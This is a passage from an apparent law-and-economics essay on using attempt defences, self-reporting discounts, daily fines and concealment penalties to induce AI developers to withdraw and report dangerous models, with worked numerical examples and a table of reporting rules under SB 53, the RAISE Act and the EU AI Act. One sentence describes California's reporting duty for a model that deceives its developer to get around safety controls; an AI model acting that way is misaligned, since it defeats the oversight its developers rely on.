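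Punishing an attempt as heavily as the completed offence gives people no reason to stop once they have begun. Suppose arson and attempted arson both carry ten years. A man who has poured petrol around a warehouse but not yet lit it, and who has a one-half chance of conviction, already faces five expected years in prison, and walking away won't reduce them. Samuel Kramer analysed attempts as a problem of marginal deterrence in *An Economic Analysis of Criminal Attempt* (1990).

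Cutting the sentence for attempted arson to four years would save the man three expected years if he walked away. But it would also reduce the sentence for arsonists who fail only through bad luck, such as damp matches. If half of all attempts fail this way, the expected sentence for someone who sets out to burn a warehouse falls from 5 years to 3.5.

An abandonment defence avoids this problem because it helps only people who choose to stop. The Model Penal Code grades most attempts as seriously as the completed crime, but provides a defence for anyone who gives up the plan completely and voluntarily. German law has a similar rule, which lawyers there call a golden bridge. English law has no such defence, though a judge can shorten the sentence.

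Under the Code, people who stop because a guard has appeared cannot use the defence. This makes sense if the guard has made the crime impossible. But some offenders could still finish, and a lighter penalty might persuade them to stop. However, an arsonist who could always avoid punishment by leaving when a guard appeared would risk much less by starting. A reasonable compromise would be to give offenders who stop when they could still finish a shorter sentence, but not an acquittal.

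None of this helps the AI company, because abandonment is a defence to an attempt and the company completed its offence on the day it released the model. Conduct offences in general have this weakness, since the earlier the law treats an offence as complete, the sooner an offender loses this defence. Under German arson law, a court may reduce or waive the sentence if the arsonist voluntarily puts out the fire before it does substantial damage. An AI law could offer the same to a developer that withdraws a dangerous model before it hurts anyone.

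### Why confessing should cost less than getting caught

If a company quietly withdraws a dangerous model, the authorities still don't know about the danger, and other developers may be about to make the same mistake. Persuading the company to report is harder than persuading it to stop, because reporting makes a possible punishment certain.

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed how the state can encourage violators to report themselves. If the fine is f and the chance of detection is p, a violator who keeps quiet expects to pay pf, so reporting is cheaper if the fine for those who report is just below pf. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a $1,000 fine with a 10 per cent chance of detection, where the expected fine is $100 and violators will report if doing so costs them $95, or even $99. Deterrence hardly changes, because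 breaking the law costs almost as much as before.

The state saves money because it doesn't have to find people who come forward. Suppose firms cause 1,000 spills a year in a lake, each spill costs $400 to investigate, and one investigation in ten finds the culprit. The state spends $400,000 and collects $100,000 in fines. If every firm reports and pays $99, the state collects $99,000 and has nothing to investigate, though it must stay ready to investigate any unreported spill. Firms that dislike risk also benefit, because they pay a small, certain fine instead of risking a large one.

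A reporting discount is possible even for offences that carry the maximum penalty, because the expected penalty is below the maximum whenever detection is uncertain. But the discount doesn't restore the difference in penalty between offences. If a fairly safe illegal release and a very dangerous one both carry a $10 billion fine, an offender who reports either one pays just under $4 billion.

Prison sentences are harder to reduce by enough to encourage reporting. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a 40 per cent chance of a 20-year sentence is as bad as a certain sentence of a little under six years, so a manager should accept any shorter sentence in exchange for reporting. But if the worst part is going to prison at all, as Polinsky and Shavell suggest for white-collar offenders, even one year may be too long. With their weights of 200 for the first year and 10 for each later year,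 a 40 per cent chance of 20 years comes to 156, compared with 200 for one certain year. The law would have to promise such managers no prison at all to get them to report.

### Paying for repairs

Reporting also affects whether anyone repairs the damage. Innes (1999) pointed out in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* that firms that keep quiet clean up only if the authorities catch them, whereas firms that report always do the clean-up that is worth doing. Suppose each spill in the lake will do another $500 of harm unless the firm spends $200 to clean it up. If nobody reports, 900 of the 1,000 spills stay in the water and do another $450,000 of harm, which the firms could have prevented for $180,000.

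The cost of the clean-up also discourages firms from reporting. Let c be that cost, r the fine for a firm that reports and f the fine for one that the authorities catch. A firm that reports pays r + c. A silent firm expects to pay p(f + c), because it has to clean up only if caught. The firm therefore reports only if

f ≥ [r + (1 − p)c]/p.

In the lake example, the fine for silence has to be at least $1,800, even if firms that report pay no fine. Innes found that the state can impose heavier penalties on silent firms at no cost, because firms that report never pay them, and can then achieve the same deterrence with less enforcement. But this works only if the maximum fine is high enough. If the fine can't exceed $1,000, the state has to raise the chance of detection from 10 to about 17 per cent instead.

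The same formula applies to the AI company. Suppose it would have to spend $2 billion retraining its model to remove the dangerous ability, whether it reported the problem or regulators caught it. If the chance of detection is 40 per cent, the fine for silence must be at least $3 billion, even if there is no fine for reporting.

Once a disaster has begun and the company owes more than it has, it has no financial reason to pay for shutting down the remaining copies of the model. Its managers could still earn shorter sentences by helping, but the reduction would have to be large to motivate them. At a 5 per cent discount rate, cutting a sentence from 20 years to 15 is worth only as much as avoiding about two years in prison starting today.

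### Fines for each day of violation

A daily fine gives an offender a reason to stop today instead of next month. In September 2025, the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to put their most advanced systems through a federal evaluation programme. A company that deployed a system without complying would owe at least $1 million for each day of the violation.

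That minimum is too low for a successful product. If a model earns $10 million a day and the chance of detection is 40 per cent, a $1 million daily fine has an expected cost of only $400,000 a day. The fine would have to be at least $25 million a day to make stopping worthwhile. The ceiling would not prevent a fine of that size, because a company worth $500 billion could pay it for almost 55 years.

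The bill's minimum also stays the same however dangerous the system is. A company that discovered its model could help make a virus would face the same minimum as the day before. If the daily fine rose to $100 million once the company knew, it would have a strong reason to stop then. As with required tests, the law would have to treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

Daily fines can discourage reporting. After 100 days at $25 million a day, a company that confesses owes $2.5 billion, while one that quietly withdraws its model expects to pay $1 billion. The law therefore has to reduce the accumulated fine to just under $1 billion for companies that report.

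A daily fine is useless if the offender can't stop. A company that has published its model's weights cannot recall them, so fining it for every day they remain available would only bring it closer to bankruptcy. The law could instead fine it for each day it fails to do something useful, such as warning companies that make DNA to order.

### Penalties for hiding evidence

Punishing concealment as a separate offence can cancel the advantage of hiding evidence, but only if the sentence for the original offence is far enough below the maximum. If hiding evidence halves the chance of detection, the combined sentence must be at least twice the original one, so the original offence can carry no more than ten years under a 20-year maximum.

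The problem is smaller when hiding the evidence falls to someone other than the offender, because the maximum penalty applies to each person separately. Suppose a manager tells an engineer to delete the logs of an illegal release. The manager may already face 20 years, but the engineer may have had no part in the release. In that case the engineer faces no penalty yet and has a good reason to refuse. Whistle-blower protections, such as those in California's SB 53, give the engineer a safer way to object.

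Hit-and-run laws provide some evidence on how well concealment offences work. Using Italian data from 1996 to 2016, Castriota found that drivers were about 20 per cent more likely to flee after an accident in the dark, when they had a better chance of escaping. Two reforms that raised the penalty for fleeing had no significant effect. But the penalty may influence a company more, because it has days to think and lawyers to consult, while a driver decides within seconds and often in a panic.

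Offenders may also find other ways to escape punishment. Theroux and Umbeck found some evidence that drunk drivers became more likely to offer bribes after Ohio toughened its drunk-driving law.

American water law can punish failing to report a spill more heavily than causing it. The person in charge of a ship or plant must report a harmful oil spill immediately or face up to five years in prison, whereas a negligent violation carries up to one year. Prosecutors can't use the report against the individual who made it, except in a prosecution for lying. An AI law that requires reports might need a similar rule, because the US Constitution protects individuals, but not companies, from having to incriminate themselves.

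### Reporting only what would come out anyway

Offenders can abuse a reporting discount by waiting to see whether the authorities are on their way. Suppose violators who face a $1,000 fine report only when an inspector calls to make an appointment, which happens one time in ten. They then pay the reduced fine of $99 only in those cases, so their average penalty falls from $100 to $9.90 and the law loses nine-tenths of its deterrent effect.

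Even without a warning, some offenders know that they are more likely than others to be caught. Suppose half of the firms have an 18 per cent chance of detection and the other half have a 2 per cent chance, so the average is still 10 per cent. If reporting costs $99, firms in the first half report, because they would otherwise expect to pay $180, while the rest expect to pay only $20 and keep quiet. The state therefore hears mostly about the violations it was most likely to discover.

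The US Environmental Protection Agency has tried to prevent this kind of abuse. Its audit policy waives or reduces the punitive part of a fine if a company finds its own violation, reports it within 21 days and corrects it promptly. The company has to come forward before regulators would have found the violation, and violations revealed by legally required monitoring don't qualify. The agency can still take away any profit from the violation, so a company can't gain by breaking the law and then confessing.

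Even with these safeguards, companies may use the policy mainly to report minor violations. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared cases under the policy with those the agency found through ordinary enforcement. They concluded that the typical self-reported violation was relatively minor.

The policy also excludes violations that caused serious harm or may have put the public in imminent danger. A similar exclusion would be a mistake in an AI law, because it would deny the discount to developers whose models could kill millions of people, and the authorities most need to hear from those developers.

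Regulators can also reward reporting with fewer inspections. *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* (Stafford, 2008) found in a theoretical model that more lenient future enforcement leads companies to look for, repair and report more violations. A developer could exploit such a policy by reporting trivial incidents to keep inspectors away from a serious one. To prevent this, the regulator would have to keep making some random inspections and compare the results with the developer's reports.

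### What AI developers have to report

The main AI laws require developers to report certain incidents, but usually only after someone has suffered harm.

| Law | Incidents that developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Injuries or deaths from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
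| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same incidents as in California | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to health or property, and major disruption of infrastructure | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days for developers that follow the EU's voluntary code |

California's rule on deception is the main exception, because it can apply before anyone gets hurt. It covers cases outside tests designed to provoke deception, where a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

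Many near misses fall outside these definitions. Slabe cites a Lawfare analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who concluded that the new state laws arguably did not require anyone to report the Hugging Face incident. The company that discovered its model could help make a virus might not have to report that discovery either, since nothing has happened yet. SB 53 would forbid it to make misleading statements about the danger, but would not clearly require it to say anything. The European code goes further, because signatories promise to update their safety reports when they learn that a model's risks have materially changed.

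The penalties for silence are also small compared with the cost of repairs. California's $1 million maximum applies only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, although smaller ones have the same duty to report. If reporting would force a company to spend $2 billion on retraining, and being caught would mean paying for the retraining as well as the penalty, reporting is cheaper on average than silence only if the chance of detection is above 99.95 per cent. For a developer with a turnover of €40 billion, the European maximum is €1.2 billion, which would lower that threshold to about 63 per cent for a €2 billion repair.

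SB 53 offers no fixed discount for developers that report their own violations. It does keep incident reports out of public records, which makes reporting less damaging to a company's reputation. But developers may still worry about other laws. A promise of leniency from one regulator is worth less if others can punish the company for what it reveals. Slabe notes that Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI under its consumer-protection laws in August 2026, after 15 states had demanded records and tighter controls.

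A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require incident reports and independent audits. The audits could do more than the duty to report. If they raised the chance of detection from 40 to 90 per cent, the fine needed to make the company report and retrain its model would fall from $3 billion to about $220 million.
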